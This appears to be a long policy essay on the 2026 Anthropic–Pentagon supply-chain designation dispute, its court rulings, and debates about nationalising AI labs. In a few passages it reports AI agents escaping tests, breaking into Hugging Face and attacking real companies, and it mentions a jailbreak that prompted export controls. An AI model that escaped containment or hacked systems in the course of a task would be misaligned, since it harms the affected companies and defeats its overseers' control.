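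Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use of Anthropic's products. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

Michael finished the formal justification, a four-page risk analysis, on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. He did this while still negotiating with the company, although Pentagon rules assign the task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and the letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

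### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Thompson, OpenAI accepted lawful use as the limit but kept its own technical safeguards against surveillance.

Amodei gave a much harsher description in a memo to his staff, which The Information published in early March. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused both of telling the public "straight up lies". He wrote the memo as a competitor on the day his company lost the Pentagon as a customer, so it is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

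If Thompson is right, the Pentagon accepted the arrangement that could interfere more with its work. Anthropic wanted a contractual prohibition that it had no technical means of enforcing on Claude Gov, whereas OpenAI's safeguards could stop a task. That choice fits the view that officials were punishing Anthropic for its defiance, but they may have expected that OpenAI's safeguards would not stop a task a commander needed done.

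### What Anthropic could do to a model in military hands

Anthropic handed Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested the model before anyone used it. After that, Anthropic could not read the military's requests, change the model or switch it off, whereas a lab can usually close a customer's account at any time. To replace the model, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it.

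In his analysis, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that such interference was reasonably likely, but he dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing only that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the company had tried or planned to interfere.

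Anthropic could still shape a model's behaviour through training before delivery. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The conservative outlet PJ Media reported in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Lin examined a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem.

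The Pentagon also cited two conversations as signs that Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If he is right, Anthropic came close to asking for a say in operations. But the call would have been to relax a limit, and neither prohibition covered most of what the military did with Claude.

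The other conversation was about a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court file identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop the use. The appeals judges gave the episode more weight than Lin did, because it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

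### Two laws and two definitions

Hegseth's two designations rested on the same facts, but each law defines a supply-chain risk in its own way.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
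| What it protects | National security systems | A broader class of information technology |
| Court that decided | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such a decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden attacks, such as malicious code that a hostile supplier slips into a system. A company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. Otherwise, she reasoned, the defence secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant to trust, and the limits Congress put on his power would mean nothing.

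Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its own product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty", not just a risk.

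The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. The judges also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. In their view, the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. One argument for her view is that lawyers normally interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, and this list starts with sabotage and malicious functions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered this argument and rejected it because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking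 for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

The majority's reading could affect the whole industry. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, and a lawyers' briefing published by Mondaq warns that ordinary training and safety guardrails can now count as manipulation. OpenAI's reported safeguards would seem to count too. A defence secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted both findings in Anthropic's case, even though the company had offered to help the Pentagon replace it.

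The ruling has narrower practical effects than Hegseth's original order. The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use it in unrelated business, and civilian agencies may still buy it.

### Punishment for criticism or response to a refusal

Lin found three main faults in the government's conduct. Officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. They had also violated the company's Fifth Amendment right to due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond before they acted. Finally, the § 3252 designation fell outside the statute and was also arbitrary, because its stated reasons did not fit the evidence. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

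The D.C. Circuit disagreed with her on motive and procedure, though it was reviewing only the § 4713 designation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI. The majority also treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

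Judge Katsas referred to Anthropic's support for regulation, while Judge Lin was mainly concerned with its public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and for much the same reasons, so it is unlikely that only one was a punishment for speech.

Most of Lin's evidence came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the risk had grown when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years, yet nobody in the government called the company a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

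The majority's explanation is also well supported. Hegseth made the threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to drop it if Anthropic accepted the clause. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the same three judges, including Henderson, said the refusal prompted the designation.

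Lin drew the opposite conclusion from a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected the company. This is one of her weaker points, because lawyers wrote the filing months later, and in February and March both Hegseth and Michael behaved as if a signature would settle the matter.

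The refusal probably started the conflict, and the public criticism probably made the punishment much harsher. If Anthropic had signed, it would very likely have escaped designation despite everything Amodei had written. It might have lost only its contract if it had refused quietly. Under the legal test that Lin applied, the government must prove that it would have done the same without the speech. A judge can therefore find unlawful retaliation even if the refusal was also a cause.

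The government's file also includes Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, which takes up 88 pages. In it, he called for "bright red lines" against surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. An agency's file is supposed to contain what its officials considered, so the essay's inclusion suggests that someone at the Pentagon thought it relevant. It does not show that Hegseth read the essay, or that he would have acted differently if Amodei had never written it. Michael cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO" as a reason for distrust, but he seems to have meant mainly the public fight over the contract.

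### Rehearing and appeals

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, preferably before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

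Two days later the court had still not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, which suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders while she considered the case. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

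Support for Anthropic has been unusually broad. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians. Ball, Patel and Rozenshtein also joined or filed briefs. Only the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed one for the government.

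### How Anthropic stayed in business

Anthropic survived partly because Lin suspended the orders on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth issued them. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in force. The company had an incentive to give the court a high figure, but the government's reply that Anthropic was flourishing relied on revenue earned while the orders were suspended.

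The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. By September, Anthropic put its losses from the designation in the billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It had lost a customer and a lot of business, but it was still developing and selling new models.

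Anthropic acted as a centre of power to the extent that it made a decision of public consequence and did not back down when the president and the defence secretary told it to. But it needed a federal court to limit the damage, so it relied on one part of the state for protection against another. It also did not control the outcome. It could keep Claude out of the uses it opposed only by giving up the contract, and it could not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model for the same purposes.

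### A rival, a supplier or a political opponent

Hegseth and Trump both described the dispute as a struggle over who rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Trump wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country". In a calmer statement, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The ban on all commercial activity supports this reading, since it would have weakened Anthropic far beyond its military work. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company, presumably as a warning to other labs.

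However, the veto they described hardly existed, because Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude. The government also kept seeking the company's help. Michael was still trying to close a deal after Hegseth had signed the designation. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and around the same time the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. Officials who saw Anthropic as a dangerous rival might still have needed its help, but they would have had good reason to avoid depending on its most powerful model.

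Most of what happened before 27 February is consistent with a procurement dispute. Hegseth's clause applied to every AI supplier, and only Anthropic is known to have refused it outright. A buyer whose terms are refused normally ends the contract and finds another supplier. Ball recommended this, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do it. But the Yale blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon bypassed its ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked law. A group of technology trade associations goes further in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), calling the security finding a pretext in a disagreement over commercial terms. A dispute over military terms also does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

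Party politics would explain some of this excess. Trump's post called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Amodei told his employees that the company was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. But the same administration had awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement in July 2025 and, a month later, arranged for all three branches of government to use Claude. Republican presidents nominated all three appeals judges, so the judges did not divide along party lines. Partisan hostility seems to have made the reaction worse, but not to have started the dispute.

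The case therefore only partly supports Thompson's claim that a state will not tolerate an independent power base. Officials punished a company for openly refusing them, and they resented its claim to set conditions on the military. But there is little sign that they were reacting to what Anthropic might one day be able to do with its models. On 24 February, Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a say that his other suppliers had never asked for.

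## Whether the labs' own claims bring on government action

In early March 2026, days after Hegseth announced the designation, Palantir's Alex Karp warned a summit of the venture capital firm a16z in Washington that an AI industry that expects to "take away everyone's white-collar job" and also to "screw the military" would bring about the "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur to call anyone who disagreed stupid.

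Karp's reasoning is partly about voters. He described the office workers whose jobs are threatened as "primarily Democratic-shaped people" from elite or nearly elite schools (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). An industry that takes their jobs loses support on the left, and it presumably loses the right too if it also refuses to work with the military. Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the only thing the two sides agree on is that people in his industry "should be nationalized".

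Karp had a commercial reason to want labs to settle with the Pentagon, whatever he believed about nationalisation. Palantir's software relies on leading models, including Claude, so a ban on Claude in defence work would force the company to switch models mid-contract. a16z's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026) presents his talk as being about Silicon Valley's obligations to national defence.

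Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, makes a version of this argument that leaves out jobs. He says people who compare their product to nuclear weapons should expect the government to treat them accordingly.

McCormick's warning is about what companies say. Karp's is less clear, because he spoke both of what Silicon Valley believes about jobs and of technologies that actually take them away. If the labs' claims provoke government action, executives can avoid it by speaking more carefully, but that will not help if the cause is job losses or dangerous models.

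### What the lab leaders said

Most of the statements that critics quote are Amodei's. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the warning in a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026, but his framing has shifted considerably since the first interview.

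Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, shows the shift. He calls significant and lasting job loss a "decent possibility", denies wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and says Anthropic helps customers do more with the staff they have. A month later Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Both could be right, since Amodei's original forecast runs to 2030 and a steady national unemployment rate can hide losses among young office workers. But in mid-2026 a politician who wanted to act on mass unemployment would have had to rely on a forecast.

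Amodei's best-known remark about nuclear weapons concerned chip exports rather than AI models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he called selling advanced chips to China "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Trump was then easing a ban so that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Beijing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Amodei was asking the government to restrict another company's product.

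"The Adolescence of Technology" covers several dangers of AI models, including their misuse to make biological weapons. So far, few people have had both the desire to kill on a large scale and the training to do it. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes at length, Amodei feared that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could supply the training.

In the June essay he compares current models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which the state tests and can ban. He says a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". But he says AI already has to shape all future geopolitical strategy, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

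Altman has gone further on public ownership. Just after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, he wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism presents his remark alongside Karp's, to which Musk replied "Good point". But Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman also called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". The journalist Casey Newton, quoted by Futurism, thinks that Altman does not want nationalisation, at least for now, and may have hoped that an agreement would ease the pressure on the whole industry.

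### Three explanations and their predictions

Nobody disputes that lab leaders made these claims and that the government later acted against a lab. There are at least three ways to connect the claims to the action.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation: the claims cause the action | Officials act soon after alarming statements, mainly against the people who made them | Loud warnings that nobody acts on; action against labs that said little |
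| Justification: the claims supply reasons for action that officials want on other grounds | Officials use a lab's words when they help and ignore the same words when they do not | Officials who change course because a warning persuaded them |
| Events: new capabilities and incidents cause the action | Officials act after a powerful release or an accident, whatever executives have said | Serious incidents without any response |

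These explanations can apply to different decisions, or together to the same one. For example, officials might act because of an incident but take their wording from a chief executive's old interview. The table is still useful because only provocation implies that a lab could have avoided the action by keeping quiet.

### Warnings before and after Mythos

For more than a year, the federal government did the opposite of what the warnings asked for. Trump revoked Biden's testing order and three days later signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Amodei's forecast about jobs, his January essay and his remark about North Korea all came after that, and none of them led the White House to start reviewing models.

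By the spring of 2026, a White House working group was considering a review process that might resemble Britain's. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The executive order of 2 June came within two months of the model's announcement.

Amodei gives a similar account of his own efforts. He writes that policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and that most were hard to persuade that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He says Mythos then proved "beyond doubt" that models had become strategically important. He has some interest in saying that facts, rather than his company's rhetoric, alarmed the government, but he is also admitting that years of warnings achieved little in Washington.

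The sequence favours the explanation that events, rather than the labs' claims, prompt government action, but less clearly than it first appears. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, so most people learned of its abilities from the company's own announcement, which was itself an alarming claim. However, officials could try Mythos for themselves, as the National Security Agency and British government testers did, whereas they could not test earlier warnings such as a forecast about 2030.

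Warnings worked better in the states. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois between 2025 and early 2026, before or shortly after Mythos. Legislators there did not wait for a disaster. But these laws require a lab to publish its safety procedures and report incidents, and Anthropic had asked for them, so they are not the kind of punishment that Karp and McCormick had in mind.

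### Who made the claims and who paid for them

Alarming words do not seem to provoke the state. The Pentagon designated neither Musk's company nor Altman's, though both men are among the lab leaders who have spoken most dramatically about AI. Musk has called it much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, when people ask him how to regulate it. A Russian reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* article in Minval Politika lists both men beside Amodei.

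Anthropic differed from them by publicly refusing a contract term. This supports the part of Karp's warning about rebuffing the military much better than the part about jobs. Hegseth could have made the same demand of a company that expected AI to create millions of jobs, and a public refusal would probably have angered him just as much.

The labs' claims may still have affected how harshly officials reacted. The Pentagon's court file includes Amodei's January essay, and two courts disagreed about whether the department was punishing his public statements. Smith quotes Karp with approval, but thinks the two sides are also fighting over who holds ultimate power in society, not just over messaging, jobs or compliance with the military.

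The June export control directive is also weak evidence that the labs' claims provoke government action. It followed a call from Amazon about a jailbreak, and the government then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well. Personal relations may have mattered more than either company's public warnings. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, links to an Axios report that blames "personality clashes" for Anthropic's models going offline. He calls it the best collection of behind-the-scenes gossip on the affair, and notes that much of it comes from unnamed sources close to one side or the other.

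### The nuclear comparison in other people's hands

Government officials were using the nuclear comparison well before Amodei's interview in Davos, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* shows. In 2024 a body that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both used the comparison to argue for building AI faster. Amodei used it to argue for keeping chips from China, and others use it to argue for inspections, so the comparison alone does not determine what a government should do.

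The administration's behaviour in January fits the justification explanation. If officials had taken the remark about North Korea at face value, they would have stopped the chip sales, but they were making those sales easier. Ben Thompson then used the same remark to explain why the government could not tolerate an independent Anthropic. Podcast host Rob Wiblin describes Thompson's essay as the most influential version of the charge that Anthropic was naive to resist.

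Other commentators have since quoted Amodei in support of state control. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg of a16z (2026) imagines that a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman the bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near any city, but keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg admits that it is not obvious what Truman should do, but says that anyone who objects to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power more.

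The story is a fair challenge to a lab that wants to keep control of a superweapon, but it fits the 2026 dispute less well. The fictional firm can disarm bombs it has already delivered, whereas Anthropic could not switch off the version of Claude that the military was running. Torenberg also writes that if Amodei is right, he has access to such a weapon "right now", but Amodei had mostly been describing systems that do not exist yet.

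The same change of tense occurs in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, an essay by Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO. Daalder first reports accurately that Amodei thinks AI "may be approaching" the point where it resembles nuclear material. A few paragraphs later, he writes that the United States asks "nothing" of a company whose chief executive calls its technology comparably dangerous. Daalder wrote this around the end of July, seven weeks after the Commerce Department had forced two of that company's models offline. But he is right that no general federal law on AI safety existed, which suggests that the nuclear comparison had persuaded columnists more than Congress.

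Supporters of tighter control also come from both political camps, as Karp predicted. Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing national security journalist, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to seize the companies. On the conservative site Townhall, Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply lessons from nuclear policy to AI and keep humans accountable for it. Both treat AI as too dangerous for ordinary business rules, and so far the two camps agree that the state should do more. They may not agree on seizing the companies, because governments can control a technology as they control nuclear weapons without owning the firms that make it.

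Even a modest safety proposal can be used against the lab that made it. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) begins with Anthropic's suggestion that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman unfairly presents this as permission to kill up to 50. A threshold for banning a product does not excuse smaller harms, which the courts can still punish. But he could make this argument only because Anthropic had named a number.

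Some writers want to drop the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. M.G. Siegler, a technology investor and columnist, wants the industry to "de-escalate from that analogy" because even the people who fear AI most accept that it has good uses, and he doubts that a nuclear bomb has any. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, keeps part of the comparison. He told the journalist Derek Thompson that only governments should have nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the American warheads, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology. On this view, a lab makes a general-purpose product and works with the state to keep the few forbidden subjects out of it.

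The nuclear comparison does not automatically favour the government either. War on the Rocks notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this and that members of Congress have tried to limit the power. Anyone who worries about one person controlling a nuclear arsenal has the same reason to worry about a chief executive deciding alone when to release a dangerous model, or a president deciding alone how to use it.

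### Jobs lead to ownership, weapons to access

The two kinds of claim tend to come with different remedies. In the section of his June essay on weapons and safety, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release. In the section on jobs, he asks for wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if the job losses are large and permanent, a basic income. He suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions "universal capital accounts", which would give everyone some investments.

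Similarly, officials in Washington cited security to justify the June order and the export directive, which both concerned access to models. Proposals for public shareholdings usually rest on arguments about the distribution of wealth. A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, sets out the usual reasoning: the public paid for much of the research behind AI, it will bear the burden of any disruption, and the shareholders of a few companies could take most of the gains. In early June Trump said that taxpayers should be "essentially a partner" in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders wants a public fund to hold half the shares, with voting rights and seats on the boards.

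Some technology enthusiasts also accept the principle of public ownership. Panellists on the podcast Moonshots, who have usually been fierce critics of government meddling, dismissed Sanders's proposed 50% stake as unrealistic but suggested a public stake of 5–10% as a condition of operating in the United States. They argued mostly that AI companies depend on American land, data and energy, so fear of lost jobs is not the only reason people support public ownership.

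Claims about weapons can also lead to calls for government ownership. Ackerman argues for seizure from both kinds of danger at once, and Daalder's title is about who may own the technology. The pattern is therefore only a tendency, and it is partly a result of the law. A president can use export controls to restrict access to a product within hours, but a new tax or a compulsory transfer of shares needs Congress. If restricting access had needed Congress and acquiring shares had not, officials worried about cyberattacks might have acquired shares first.

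So far, the labs' claims about jobs have led to proposals, while their claims about weapons have coincided with government orders. The claims themselves explain this difference poorly, since the forecast of mass unemployment was at least as prominent and came earlier. Events explain it better, because by the summer of 2026 AI models had demonstrably found thousands of software flaws but had not caused anything like 10% unemployment.

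### What the public feared already

Public worry about AI taking jobs also predates Amodei's best-known warning, so lab leaders did not have to persuade an unconcerned public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, nine months before his interview with Axios, and 64% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025 found 71% concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". The two polls' questions differ too much to show whether worry grew in between.

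Neither survey asked about public ownership, and people can fear for their jobs without wanting the government to run OpenAI. Any poll on nationalisation would also need careful wording. When Zeteo, the news outlet that published Ackerman's column, posted it on Instagram, many commenters apparently thought he wanted to rescue the companies' owners. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant the opposite, and the new subtitle proposed giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

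Some of the anger is directed at data centres. Amodei sees this hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, although residents also have direct reasons to object, such as higher electricity prices. He says AI companies should pay for any increase in those prices, which Anthropic has promised to do. If he is right about the cause, that promise will not satisfy people who are worried about their jobs, and a lab may face opposition at local planning meetings long before Congress votes on its shares.

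### The Hugging Face attack and the FTC

The best test of the events explanation should be an incident in which nobody intended harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. No executive had to argue that AI could be dangerous. Baker Botts describe increased pressure from federal agencies after this attack and similar breaches. Their main example is the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several leading AI companies, in which they expect the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

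But the attack probably did not start that investigation. Axios reported in September that the investigation had been under way for weeks and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If so, the FTC had other reasons for opening it. Companies can deceive the public by exaggerating what their products can do as well as by playing down the risks. The attack may later have broadened the inquiry or made it more urgent.

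The attack's influence is clearer in the White House Accord of 29 September. According to Baker Botts, the signatories promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely describes what happened in July. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

Even so, the federal response was mild. Trump preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping new legislation. One reason, according to the Foreign Affairs article in Minval Politika, is that the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported had alarmed Washington but were remote from most people's lives and had not caused large-scale damage. The article argues that such incidents probably cannot sustain the political pressure needed for a lasting system of oversight.

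Smith expects governments to regulate AI agents seriously only after someone uses one in a terrible attack, much as the world ignored the danger of airliners as weapons until 11 September 2001. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that the first "genuinely terrifying" demonstrations, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince officials that AI was a decisive military technology. Something close to his hacking example has now happened, though the target was a software platform, not a power grid. The government responded with a voluntary agreement. Either the demonstration was not frightening enough, or officials need more than fear before they take over an industry.

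Lab leaders may have had more influence on what officials looked for. Amodei's June proposal listed four risks for mandatory testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The three areas the Super Intelligence Force chose to study in October largely match the first three. Researchers had used these categories for years, so the overlap does not prove that anyone copied Anthropic. The Force did not choose to study jobs, though Amodei had warned about them just as publicly.

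### The suspicion that fear is good for business

The FTC chair suspects that safety rules could become a "moat" against competitors. That could be true even if no one is lying, because an executive can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and also notice that his company could afford to comply with the rules more easily than a start-up could.

Anthropic's June proposal gives some support to each side. Testing would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small developers. But a new company trying to catch the leaders would eventually cross the threshold, and would then need to pay, before it had many customers, for the kind of outside testing and strong security that Anthropic already has. The proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases. The company had reason to take that power seriously in June, when it lost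 its two best models for over two weeks.

The chip remark is more open to this suspicion than the testing proposal. A ban on selling advanced chips to China would slow Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic would give up nothing comparable. Amodei's argument for the ban could still be correct, but his warning alone should carry less weight because the ban would also serve his commercial interest. The jobs forecast, by contrast, frightens office workers and gives politicians a reason to tax AI companies, and it is hard to see which competitor it would keep out.

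Amodei "completely" rejects a related criticism, common in the industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing". He writes that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he considers it his duty to be open about them. He describes public concern in response as "democratic accountability working as it should".

The best argument for his position, which holds whether or not he is trusted, is that labs know more about their models than anyone else. If they stay silent about a danger they believe in, officials will learn of it late, possibly from an attack. Officials who discovered that a company had hidden such a belief would also have good reason to treat the company more harshly. Silence might therefore delay the conflict that Karp predicted and make it worse. But a lab could disclose a risk without vivid comparisons to North Korea, for example by publishing its test results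 in plain language.

If officials punish candour, labs will have a reason to disclose less, and problems at other labs could then go undiscovered. In July, as Daalder recounts, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs, where it discovered that its models had broken out of a test and attacked real companies. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet.

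## Companies that once held the powers of a state

Some critics of the labs take their precedents from business history instead of nuclear policy. Their favourite is the English East India Company, which began as an importer of spices and ended up ruling most of India. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about it, told TIME that he wrote in his 2013 proposal for one of them that the company had no modern equivalent. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. In a *New York Times* essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, he argues that the big technology companies are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its height.

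Historians use the term company-state, coined by Philip Stern, for a chartered company that also governed territory, collected taxes, made treaties and kept an army. According to a review in Connections, Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the English East India Company was from its origins as much a political body as a commercial one.

### Why rulers gave these powers away

The international relations scholars Andrew Phillips and J.C. Sharman compared several such companies in their book *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). In an article from the same year, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, they attribute the companies' rise to the weakness of European states. Around 1600, rulers could see how much Spain and Portugal had gained overseas, but most could not afford to send fleets to Asia and govern what they seized. No major state had a permanent public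 debt until England set one up in 1694.

A charter let a ruler who was short of money rely on investors to supply the capital and bear the risk. In return, the ruler gave them a monopoly on trade with a region and the rights to found colonies, hold courts, mint coins, collect taxes and wage war. This seemed less strange then than it does now, because towns, guilds and religious orders had exercised powers of government since the Middle Ages.

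The arrangement also worked better than the alternatives. Merchants who pooled their money for a single voyage could lose everything in one storm, but a permanent company could absorb the loss and keep its forts manned. Its own soldiers were cheaper and more reliable than hired protection. Its representatives could also bow to an Asian emperor without embarrassing their king.

Kings who wanted private money but would not give up control struggled to attract investors. French kings promised investors a monopoly, security for their capital and control of management, and then broke every promise. The shares were so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying them. This supports Ball's warning about how investors would react to the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, although modern American investors can go to court.

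### From a trading charter to an empire

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a fifteen-year privilege to trade with the East Indies, according to the state papers in British History Online. Dalrymple writes that their East India Company could wage war from the start. But the commentary on *Charter of the East India Company* says the first charter did not explicitly grant that power, unlike the charter of the company's Dutch rival. Later charters granted it.

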